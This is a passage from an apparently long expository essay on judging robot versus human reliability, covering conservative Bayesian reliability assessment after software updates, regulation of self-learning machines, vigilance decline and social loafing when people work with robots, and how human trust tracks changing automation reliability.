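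A demonstration staged by the seller is the least likely to be a fair sample. The robot described earlier succeeds with 95 percent of dry boxes but only 90 percent of its usual mix of dry and wet ones. If its maker uses only dry boxes, the chance of 20 successes in 20 attempts rises from 12 to 36 percent. If the maker also films five such runs and shows the best, the chance that at least one is perfect is about 89 percent. A maker can therefore usually get a perfect film in this way from a robot that fails one ordinary task in ten.

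A test can also be designed to be harder than the job. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain why such a stress test supports a claim about ordinary use. The overall failure rate is the failure rate on each type of task, weighted by how common that type is. A test that overrepresents the types on which the robot fails most will therefore show a failure rate at least as high as in normal work. If the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time in a test where three boxes in ten are wet, a buyer can expect it to succeed at least 80 percent of the time at a site with fewer wet boxes. This holds only if the wet boxes in the test resemble those at the site and the tester is right about which boxes are hard.

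Even a representative set of tasks can mislead if failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one parameter for how often the system fails and another for how likely a failure is to follow another. Suppose a robot fails 10 percent of the time overall, but after a failure the next task also fails with probability 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average. By their formula, its chance of succeeding at all of its first 20 tasks is 73 percent, compared with 12 percent if failures were independent. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. A robot that occasionally loses its camera calibration could behave like this. Testing it on several separate days would be more informative than giving it 20 tasks in one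 morning.

If an assessor suspects that test results come in clusters, a run of successes can lower their confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that this eventually happens when the assessor starts with too little confidence. The longer the run, the better it fits the theory that the system is unreliable but in a stretch without failures.

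The remaining assumptions are that the robot and its task will stay the same. A learning robot breaks the first by design, as does a human who tires, and a rainy season can change the task. In the example, a supervisor who relied on the argument after the first block would rank the three workers in exactly the reverse of the correct order for the last. Some engineers respond by discarding the record after any change. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record should still count as some evidence.

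### Reasoning from the least favourable prior

Deciding how much the early record should count after a change requires a prior for both the old and the new version, and almost nobody can justify one in full detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a mathematically convenient prior adds assumptions the assessor may have no grounds for. When there are few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer. An engineer might have good reason to be 80 percent confident that a robot fails at most 5 percent of the time, but no reason to believe anything more specific.

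Conservative Bayesian inference starts from limited beliefs of this kind, which are compatible with infinitely many priors. It finds the prior that gives the least confidence, after the update, in the claim the engineer wants to make. Any other prior compatible with her stated beliefs would give at least as much confidence.

Suppose the claim is that the robot fails at most 10 percent of the time, and it has succeeded 20 times in 20. The least favourable prior places the engineer's 80 percent at a failure rate of exactly 5 percent, the highest rate her belief allows. It places the other 20 percent just above 10 percent, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. For a clean record of *n* tasks, confidence in the claim is then

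C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n],

where θ is the engineer's initial confidence, ε the failure rate it refers to, and *p* the limit in the claim. Here C is about 92 percent. Had she started only 50 percent confident, it would be about 75 percent. The uniform prior gives 89 percent whatever she believes.

The amount of testing a self-driving car needs depends heavily on the assessor's initial beliefs. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim that a car has no more fatal events per mile than human drivers had in 2013. An assessor who starts 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 percent confidence in the claim, instead of the 275 million that classical statistics requires. An assessor who starts only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. The reduction of about 200 million miles therefore depends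 on evidence gathered before the road test, such as verification of simple backup systems that can stop the car. With these initial beliefs, no amount of driving without a death can justify a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer than human drivers.

The answer is conservative only for a particular claim, set of beliefs and kind of data. Salako and Muhammad show how missing detail can make it too optimistic. Their monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. A log that doesn't distinguish between the two does no harm until the monitor first fails. In one comparison after a single failure, an assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 1,000 times as many further successes to regain 95 percent confidence as an assessor who knew only that the monitor had failed. The second assessor would have declared the monitor safe far too early.

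The least favourable prior also changes with the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the probability that software completes its next *m* tasks without a failure. For the engineer who starts 80 percent confident, it gives a robot with 20 straight successes at least a 34 percent chance of 20 more. The uniform prior gives 51 percent. The least favourable prior for this question places the doubtful 20 percent at a failure rate of about 8.5 percent, rather than just above 10 percent. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives overly optimistic results.

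### When the new version is probably no worse

Suppose the maker installs a new version of the software. The assessor cannot simply add the old version's successes to the new one's, but she may have reason to think the new version is at least as reliable. Zhao and colleagues call her confidence in this φ. They then look for the least favourable joint prior for the two versions' failure rates that is consistent with φ and her other beliefs.

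In their main case the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. How far the new version must drive before it earns the same confidence depends on φ:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

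A doubt of one percent requires 19 million miles. A doubt of 20 percent requires more than twice the 69 million miles that the old version needed when it had no driving record. The requirement is higher even though the assessor now has more evidence, because she was 90 percent confident in the old version's design before it drove at all, whereas her only belief about the new version is that it is probably no worse than the old one. If she has direct evidence about the new design, she should state it as a further belief. Without it, and with φ at 10 percent or below, the method guarantees no confidence, however good the old record is.

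A second oddity is that as the old version's clean record grows, confidence in the new version rises at first but eventually falls. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, attribute this to φ not specifying how the comparison depends on how good the old version is. Someone can be 80 percent sure that the new version is no worse than the old, yet think it is probably worse if the old version is superb. A longer clean record makes it more likely that the old version is superb, so that possibility gets more weight.

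The problem disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger belief, that the new version is no worse than the old one with probability φ, however reliable the old one was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. Adding an independent monitor that can stop the machine justifies this belief, because the new version should then fail dangerously only in situations where the old one did too. Fixing a known fault may also justify it. Replacing the whole system with one built by better methods does not, since the old system may have been an unusually good product of a worse process. Retraining a policy seems closer to replacing it than to repairing it, because the changes are not confined to one fault.

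Under unconditional improvement, if the old version has a very long clean record, the formula for C applies to the new version, with φ replacing θ and *n* counting only the new version's tasks. Suppose the supervisor wants to show that a robot flings a parcel at most once in 1,000 tasks. Based on the robot's design, she is 80 percent confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000, and she is 90 percent confident that the update did no harm. The lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs is as follows.

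| Tasks done by the new version without a serious failure | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the old record | 80% | 91% | 98% |
| Counting a very long clean old record | 90% | 96% | 99% |

The old record helps most when the new version has done little. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) reports the same result for a related problem. But the first column shows that until the new version has its own record, even an endless clean record for the old one guarantees no more confidence than the supervisor has in the update.

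Salako and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on the history of similar changes. If the maker has issued 20 updates and none did harm, a Beta-Binomial model with a uniform prior gives a 21/22 chance, or about 95 percent, that the next one will be harmless too. Reaching 99 percent takes 98 harmless updates in a row. Several teams that retrained robots on the robots' own work have reported rounds that made performance worse, so 99 percent would be an optimistic starting point for a new learning robot. The risk also accumulates with each update. If ten updates each have a 99 percent chance of doing no harm, and the risks are independent, the chance that none of them does harm is about 90 percent.

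The same reasoning applies when the machine stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. Adverse situations make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse. For each season, she is also 80 percent confident that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000. She wants to show that in summer it fails in at most one in 1,000. After 200 summer situations without a failure, she can be at least 84.4 percent confident of this if she ignores the winter record, and at least about 89.9 percent confident if she adds 1,000 winter situations without a failure. The winter record replaces about 120 summer situations, but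 making it longer soon stops helping. The seasonal figures are illustrative, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

All of these methods compare a robot before and after a change. They work much better for a robot that is updated occasionally than for one that changes with every task, which may never stay the same long enough to count as a version. A supervisor could make such a robot easier to assess by freezing it for a few thousand tasks at a time, but it would learn more slowly.

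### How regulators handle products that change

Regulators have the same problem, since a learning product may behave differently a year after they approve it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices with AI software to submit a predetermined change control plan. The agency authorises the planned changes as part of the original marketing application, and the maker can then introduce them without filing a new one (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The plan should describe the intended modifications, set out the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

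A company whose software finds fractures in X-ray images might write a plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, test each version on a fixed set of images, and keep the old version if the new one misses more fractures. Teaching the software to look for tumours would lie outside that plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission.

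The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued on August 18, 2025. An earlier final version dates from December 2024. The document is guidance, which, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, does not create legally enforceable duties. A plan gives the regulator grounds for a high φ before the change happens, because the maker has committed to tests that a harmful update should fail. This works only for changes the maker can foresee and harms the tests can detect.

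The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) puts more emphasis on who checks the machine. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but six high-risk categories need an outside assessor. Baker McKenzie (2025) lists two that involve learning. The first is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and the second is machinery with such systems built in, where the rule covers only those systems. The Regulation also forbids a self-evolving machine from acting beyond its defined task and movement space, so it may learn only within limits the manufacturer set in advance.

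The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. The original text gave January 14, but IBF Solutions lists the corrected dates. According to the French organisation EUROGIP, a machine with a vision system that detects people, for example, could also have come under the EU's AI Act. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, amends the Machinery Regulation to reduce this overlap. In *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, Intertek expects the AI safety duties for machinery to arrive through further legal acts under the Machinery Regulation, and says the January 2027 date has not moved. Manufacturers therefore know when the main rules begin, but not yet everything those acts will require.

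If a parcel robot's learning component only chooses how to grip a parcel, and a separate conventional system stops the arm when someone comes near, the robot seems to fall outside the two categories for self-evolving safety functions, but it falls inside them if it learns to recognise people and stops on that basis. Keeping the stopping system separate also makes the statistics easier, because engineers can verify a simple system by conventional means and its reliability need not change when the gripping policy does.

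## Whether a human's possible loss of effort is a reason to trust the robot more

A supervisor might argue for the fixed robot over the human as follows:

1. The robot performs well at first.
2. A machine does not tire or slacken.
3. A human may.
4. Therefore the robot deserves more trust.

If "more trust" means more than she gave the robot before, the conclusion does not follow. The fixed robot succeeds 90 times in 100 whether the human is alert or half asleep, so calibrated trust in it does not change. If it means more trust than the human deserves, she has to compare the two, and the premises contain no comparison. In the table, the human's performance falls, but the human is more reliable than the fixed robot for five blocks, equals it in the sixth, and is still three successes ahead in total after nine. The human is therefore the better choice for any job of up to 900 tasks.

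The first premise is based on a short record and leaves out that the human started out better. The second is true in that robots don't get bored or have sore arms, but their reliability can still fall as parts wear and surroundings change. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, so it matters how much people decline, when, and why.

### Unable or unwilling

A person's performance can get worse because they become less able or because they try less hard. Fatigue is mostly a loss of ability, and rest remedies it. Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. Someone who loafs is less willing to try, but could do better at once.

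The vigilance decrement, the decline in how often people detect rare events as they spend longer watching for them, is harder to classify as inability or unwillingness. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews the competing explanations. Overload theories hold that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Underload theories hold that the work is so dull that attention drifts. Opportunity-cost theories hold that people weigh, usually without being aware of it, the value of carrying on against that of doing something else. If watchers' resources have run out, they are unable to continue as before, but if their minds have moved to something more rewarding, they are closer to being unwilling.

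Experiments support more than one of these explanations, since making a task either harder or easier can worsen the decline. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that no single theory is enough to explain it. They also point to recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline, which is hard to explain if people have simply run out of resources.

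### What Mackworth found

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round like a clock hand in regular steps and report the occasional double step. In results he published in 1948, detections dropped steeply during the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) notes that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

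The size of the decline varies a good deal. In three early curves from different laboratories, reproduced by Klein and Feltmate, detections fell within two hours from about 85 to 75 percent in one and from around 70 to just over 50 percent in the others. The human in the table loses 13 points, which is within this range, but declines slowly at first and faster later, whereas Mackworth's watchers lost most at the start. Individuals also rarely follow the average curve, according to Hemmerich and colleagues, so a supervisor cannot use it to predict how one worker will decline.

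Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell defects from harmless marks (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before reporting one (the criterion). The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of real defects reported, F is the share of false alarms, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. An inspector who catches 90 percent of defects and wrongly flags 10 percent of good boards has a d′ of about 2.6. If she later catches 80 percent and flags 4 percent, her d′ is still about 2.6. She misses twice as many defects, but only because she has become more reluctant to report them.

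A meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995), which Klein and Feltmate describe, found that sensitivity usually fell. Across 138 experimental conditions, the average effect size was 0.73 and the median 0.55. Critics reply that many watchers raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hit rate (H), which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think it goes too far to reject sensitivity losses altogether. The newest paper that Lupiáñez and colleagues cite, by McCarley and colleagues (2026), reports changes in the criterion, in lapses and in guessing, but none in sensitivity. If that holds up, many people who miss more signals late in a watch could still recognise the ones they miss.

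### Experts who did not decline

Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters largely produce the decrement themselves by making people keep a pointless watch. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that detection also gets worse over time in realistic studies of automated driving and in military surveillance. But evidence from ordinary work is scarce. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found only four earlier real-world studies among 608 papers on the subject.

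Their own study covers 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers the experts detected did not change measurably over runs of up to 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes. Over these runs, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In part of the data, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, which suggests that the change was not due to easier cases coming later. After a break, the experts recalled more women again, so rest made them slightly less accurate overall.

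In a similar Norwegian study, detected cancers did fall, by about 5 percent over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19 percent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers in both countries become more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on, and that in Norway this led them to miss some cancers.

The experts in England set their own pace, chose their own breaks and cared about the result. A tumour also stays on the image until someone looks at it, while a radar blip disappears. A human who sorts parcels handles each one and can look again, so the job is closer to reading mammograms than to watching radar. Standing beside a robot and waiting for it to drop a parcel is much more like Mackworth's task. The research on vigilance is therefore a stronger reason to doubt people who watch robots than people who do the work themselves.

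### Checking boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot. They recruited 44 students to look for defects such as scratches and cracked capacitors in 320 images of circuit boards, and analysed data from 42. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students examined and for how long.

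One group worked alone, while a robot arm called Panda worked separately on other boards. The other group checked boards after Panda, with red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had decided in advance where the marks would go. Each group saw four blocks of 80 images, with 24 defects per block. The marks covered every defect in the first three blocks but left out five in the fourth, so the robot appeared to catch 94.8 percent overall.

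People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working with the robot found 3.3. Yet the groups did not differ detectably in any measure of effort. Both uncovered roughly 90 percent of each image and sped up from about 19 to 11 seconds per image. Both also said they had tried hard, felt responsible and done a good job. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They compare this to pilots who look at a display but fail to notice that the aircraft is in the wrong mode.

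The evidence for loafing is weaker than the difference in averages suggests. It depends on five defects and 42 students, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, so a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Practice could also explain part of the gap, because the group working alone had spent three blocks finding defects unaided, while the robot group had seen no unmarked defects before the fourth. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people filled gift bags alone or with a partner. Working with a robot did not reduce performance, although people who did so tended to report the least effort.

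Still, the result fits how people behave with human partners. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people who rechecked chemical products after a nearly faultless colleague had checked them did less and less checking over time, and missed more errors than people who worked alone. People generally loaf more when a partner performs well, when their work duplicates someone else's, and when nobody can tell who contributed what. All three conditions can hold when a human rechecks a reliable robot's work.

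### How the robot's record changes the human's

If people pay less attention because the robot has done well, the robot's good record is partly responsible for their decline, and the human's reliability is not independent of the robot's. This possibility is missing from the argument, which presents the decline as a fact about humans alone.

This matters whenever a person serves as a backup. A human and a robot in sequence miss a defect only if both miss it. In the circuit-board experiment, the robot missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2 percent. People working alone missed about 15 percent of those five. An engineer who assumed that the person's misses were independent of the robot's would multiply the two figures and expect the pair to miss 0.8 percent of all defects. But people who worked with the robot missed 34 percent of the five, so the pair missed 1.8 percent of all defects. That is far fewer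 than the robot missed alone, but more than twice as many as the engineer would expect.

In this arrangement, the human's loss of effort is a reason to rely on the robot less. Suppose the supervisor lets the fixed robot's parcels go out because the human catches most of its ten failures per block. If the human stops checking carefully, more of the robot's mistakes reach customers, even though the robot is as reliable as before. If the supervisor then gives the robot more of the work, the human has even less reason to check.

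A strong robot can also discourage a person who competes with it. In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues had 60 people count the letter G in strings of characters and put a block in the matching bin while a robot arm did the same beside them. Each person played ten two-minute rounds for prizes of up to $3.80. A person had a 50 percent chance of winning if the scores were equal, plus or minus one percentage point for each point they were ahead or behind. As the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, the human's fell by 1.72 points on average, or 8.4 percent. People also rated their own competence lower when the robot was faster, even after the researchers allowed for their actual scores.

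An extra point always added the same one percentage point to the chance of winning, so a player who cared only about the expected prize had no reason to slacken. Kshirsagar and colleagues had predicted the effect from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In their model a person with chance *p* of winning a prize *v* values the gamble at

pv + p(1 − p)v − λp(1 − p)v,

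where the second term is the pleasure of winning when one might have lost, the third is the disappointment of losing when one might have won, and λ says how much more losses count. If λ is 2, this comes to p²v. Against a robot that scores 5, a person who scores 20 has a 65 percent chance of a $2 prize, and one more point is worth about 2.6 cents to them. Against a robot that scores 45 the chance is 25 percent and another point is worth about 1 cent, so trying harder pays less. The model also predicts more effort for bigger prizes, however, and the experiment did not clearly show that.

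A robot's failures can lower a person's effort too. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people played a computer game in which they and a virtual robot moved boxes out of a house. For half of the players, the robot began breaking and misplacing boxes in the second game. These players' average time to answer its calls for help rose from 15 to 30 seconds, while the other group's fell from 12 to 7. Other signs of cooperation, such as how often people asked the robot for help, did not differ significantly.

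Working with a machine does not always reduce effort. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people who shared a control task with an AI agent made more control movements than people in all-human teams. Their teams did worse, probably because people were overcorrecting for the agent. In a study of 302 people in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), those who imagined processing bank loans with an AI felt somewhat more responsible for a discriminatory outcome than those paired with a human (47.8 against 40.8 on a 100-point scale). *When robots reshape teams* reports no change in mental workload or in the number of victims found when a robot joined a search-and-rescue team. People can feel responsible without checking carefully, as the circuit-board inspectors showed, but these results make it hard to predict how a particular robot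 will affect a particular worker, so a supervisor has to measure the human's reliability in the arrangement she plans to use.

### Learning, rest, pay and self-knowledge

People improve as well as decline. In the competition with the robot arm, the average human score rose from 19.7 in the first round to 22.0 in the tenth, and the mammogram readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms as they went on. An argument is one-sided if it considers only how the human might get worse or only how the robot might improve.

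Humans also recover with rest, and giving a worker a break is usually cheaper than replacing them. If a break after the fifth block restored the human in the table completely, the second half of the job would go like the first, and the total would be 930 instead of 895. That is 30 more than the fixed robot achieves and 29 more than the learning robot. Full recovery is an optimistic assumption, and *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* treats the best way to arrange breaks as an open question. But according to research cited in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (Martin, Whittaker and Johnston, 2022), even very short breaks may help by briefly raising motivation.

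Paying for effort is less dependable. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a watch improved performance only briefly. Kshirsagar and colleagues could not detect an effect of prize money, although their data do not rule out a modest one. Bonuses can also reward the appearance of effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment that offered bonuses to people working with an AI adviser and checked whether any chose to solve a problem themselves, then submitted the adviser's answer to collect the money. Making individual contributions visible may work better against loafing, since people loaf more when nobody can tell who did what. Hiding the robot's marks from the human may not fully prevent loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* predicted some loafing between human inspectors even when neither could see the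 other's findings.

A person who notices they are losing concentration can say so and ask for relief, which is an advantage over a robot that fails without warning. But people may not notice. The inspectors who worked after the robot missed more defects than the others, yet rated their own performance as highly. Martin and colleagues mention that showing people their reaction times may let them detect a decline and compensate for it. A supervisor should therefore welcome reports of tiredness but should not assume that a worker who reports nothing is alert.

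### Replacing "may" with a rate

How much a human's possible loss of effort should lower the supervisor's forecast depends on how likely she thinks the loss is. Suppose she thinks that the human will either decline as in the table, for a total of 895, or stay at 95 throughout, for a total of 950. If *q* is her probability of the decline, she expects 950 − 55*q* successes. This is below the fixed robot's 900 only if *q* is above about 91 percent, so she would have to be nearly certain of the decline to have a reason to prefer the robot for the whole job. Even if she were certain, she would expect only five more successes from the robot.

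Measuring how fast the human's reliability falls makes the argument precise. If the human starts *a* points ahead of a stationary robot and loses *d* points per block, the two are equally reliable in block 1 + a/d, and the human's running total stays ahead for fewer than 1 + 2a/d blocks. With a lead of 5 points and a loss of 1 point per block, the human is only as reliable as the robot by the sixth block, but the robot's total doesn't catch up until the eleventh. With a loss of 2 points per block, the robot's total catches up after six blocks.

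These formulas assume a steady loss, but the shape of the decline can matter as much as its size. Someone who declined as Mackworth's watchers did might score 95, 88, 85, 84, 83, 83, 82, 82, 82 and 82 over ten blocks. This person starts and ends at the same levels as the human in the table but achieves only 846 successes, and falls behind the fixed robot after three blocks. So knowing that a worker drops from 95 to 82 over the day is not enough to choose between the worker and the robot.

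Measuring the rate takes care, because a checker's misses go unrecorded unless someone else finds them. Airport security services deal with this by adding simulated threats to the X-ray images that screeners see. A supervisor could likewise mix parcels with known faults into the day's work and count how many the human catches in each block. She should do this with the robot present if the two will work together, and with the same breaks the human will have on the job.

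If the results match the table, the argument supports switching from the human to the fixed robot after the first five of the ten blocks. This gives a total of 915 successes, 15 more than the robot would achieve alone, and requires no more trust in the robot than its 90 successes per block already justify.

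## How people's trust responds when a machine gets better or worse

If the supervisor's trust stayed calibrated, it would rise with the learning robot's reliability and fall with the human's. In experiments, people's trust follows changes in a machine's reliability only loosely. Trust usually falls when the machine gets worse, though with a delay. Trust may rise when the machine gets better, but in at least one experiment it kept falling until the end.

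### An aid that improved while trust in it fell

The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University in Canada published two online experiments on this question in 2024. Participants played geologists who classified soil samples by colour. Each sample was a pattern of blue and orange squares in a 51 to 49 ratio, shown for 1.2 seconds, and participants had to say which colour was more common. An automated aid gave its recommendation before each pattern appeared.

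After 25 practice pictures without the aid, each person judged 300 pictures in six blocks of 50. After every ten pictures, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they could trust the aid. They never learned whether they or the aid had been right. They were warned that the aid's accuracy could vary from one site to the next, but were not told that it was rising or falling.

| Aid's reliability in blocks 1 to 6 (%) | People | Trust | People's own accuracy |
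|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 45 | Rose slightly, then fell | Fell |
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 53 | Fell throughout | Rose |
| 70, 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 49 | Rose for four blocks, then levelled off | No steady change |

The first experiment tested the first two groups. In the second group, trust did not recover even in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes. An aid that is right half the time in a choice between two colours is no better than guessing, so the lab ran the second experiment with a new group whose aid started at 70 percent accuracy.

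These experiments don't establish that a machine has to be about 70 percent reliable from the start for people ever to trust it. A 2007 meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon gives that idea some support, since it found that aids below roughly that level tend to harm performance. The learning robot, which starts at 70 percent, would then be just good enough. But in the first block, people with the 70 percent aid trusted it less than people with the 50 percent aid trusted theirs. If a bad first impression caused the later distrust, people should have trusted the 50 percent aid less at first. The two groups also came from separate experiments with different participants, and no group had an aid whose reliability stayed the same, so some of the decline in trust may simply come from making 300 dull judgements.

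The 70 percent figure may not apply to other work either. The 50 percent aid had shown no skill, since guessing between two colours succeeds half the time. Grabbing at random would sort almost no parcels, so a parcel robot that succeeds 50 times in 100 has shown some skill.

People whose aid improved became more accurate even as they said they trusted it less. Practice alone can't explain this, because people whose aid declined had as much practice and got worse. Participants were apparently using advice they said they didn't trust. We don't know how much they relied on it, because the experiment did not record what they would have answered without the aid. But the result fits the generally weak link between stated trust and use.

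Without feedback, a participant could judge the aid mainly by how often it agreed with them. If a person working alone is right with probability *p*, and the aid is independently right with probability *r*, the two agree with probability

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

As the aid improves from 50 to 100 percent reliability, its agreement with someone who is right 80 percent of the time rises only from 50 to 80 percent. Even a perfect aid would seem to that person to be wrong on one picture in five. For someone who is right 60 percent of the time, agreement rises only to 60 percent, so the improvement would be very hard to see. This may be why, in both experiments, trust followed reliability more closely in people who were more confident of their own ability. The lab also suggests that after a bad start, people may decide that the aid's advice is not worth considering and stop checking it, which leaves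 them no way to find out that it has improved.

### Why a failure moves trust more than a success

Trust tends to grow slowly and drop quickly. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked and fell sharply on the two trials when it failed. Failures were so rare in early studies of this kind that surprise might explain their large effect.

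Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested whether the effect still appears when failures are common. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they chose an answer, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

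On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. The size of these changes did not differ detectably between the three levels of reliability, so surprise does not seem to be the explanation.

The change in trust also depended on the consequences of the advice. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when they kept their own. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a mistake and by 1.2 when people had already been right. Similarly, a misplaced parcel that reaches a customer will probably damage the supervisor's trust more than one that a checker catches, although both are equally good evidence about the robot.

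These figures do not prove that people overreact to failure. People give failures too much weight only if their trust settles below what the machine's record supports, and we cannot tell that from the size of individual drops. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time succeeds four times for every failure, so trust in it stays level only if a failure moves trust four times as far as a success. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons where only the aid's correctness differed, failures moved trust about three times as far. At that ratio, trust would hold steady with an aid that is right 75 percent of the time, fall with a worse one and rise with a better one. Average trust after the last trial was roughly as expected: 57 for the 70 percent aid, 74 for the 80 percent aid and 82 for the 90 percent aid.

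The three-to-one ratio suggests that trust in the learning robot would fall during the first block, when it succeeds 70 times in 100, and begin to rise in the second. The same ratio partly explains the Dalhousie results. To a participant who is right 80 percent of the time unaided, the improving aid would have seemed right in only 50, 56, 62, 68, 74 and 80 percent of cases over the six blocks. Trust should then have fallen for five blocks and barely started to recover in the sixth. The declining aid should have gained trust in the first block and lost it afterwards, which is what happened. But the group that started at 70 percent should have lost trust for three blocks, and instead their trust rose, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

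Some failures may reduce trust more than others. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm meant to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, people bet $2 on the robot or on a coin toss and said how confident they were, which gave a score from −5 (sure of the coin) to 5 (sure of the robot). Scores fell by 3.4 points after a video in which the gripper failed to pick up the bottle, and by 2.5 after one in which the arm froze. Scores fell by only 0.7 after the robot smoothly threw away a stapler instead of the bottle. One participant explained that the robot was obviously able to move things but might not pick the right one. After correction for multiple tests, the evidence for differences between the kinds of failure was weak.

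Everyone then watched two videos in which the robot succeeded, and afterwards 95 percent of participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. Those who had first seen it fail averaged 3.9, compared with 4.6 for those who had first seen it succeed, so the early failure still had a small effect. Participants only watched videos and saw at most one failure, so this is weak evidence of how people would respond to a robot that fails 30 times in a block.

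### Early failures and late failures

A robot that fails mostly at the start and one that fails mostly at the end can have the same total, as the learning robot and the human nearly do. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, gave people difficult robot-handling tasks and made the robot's autonomous mode unreliable at different points in the run. These drops in reliability affected people's trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. People's trust was tied more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

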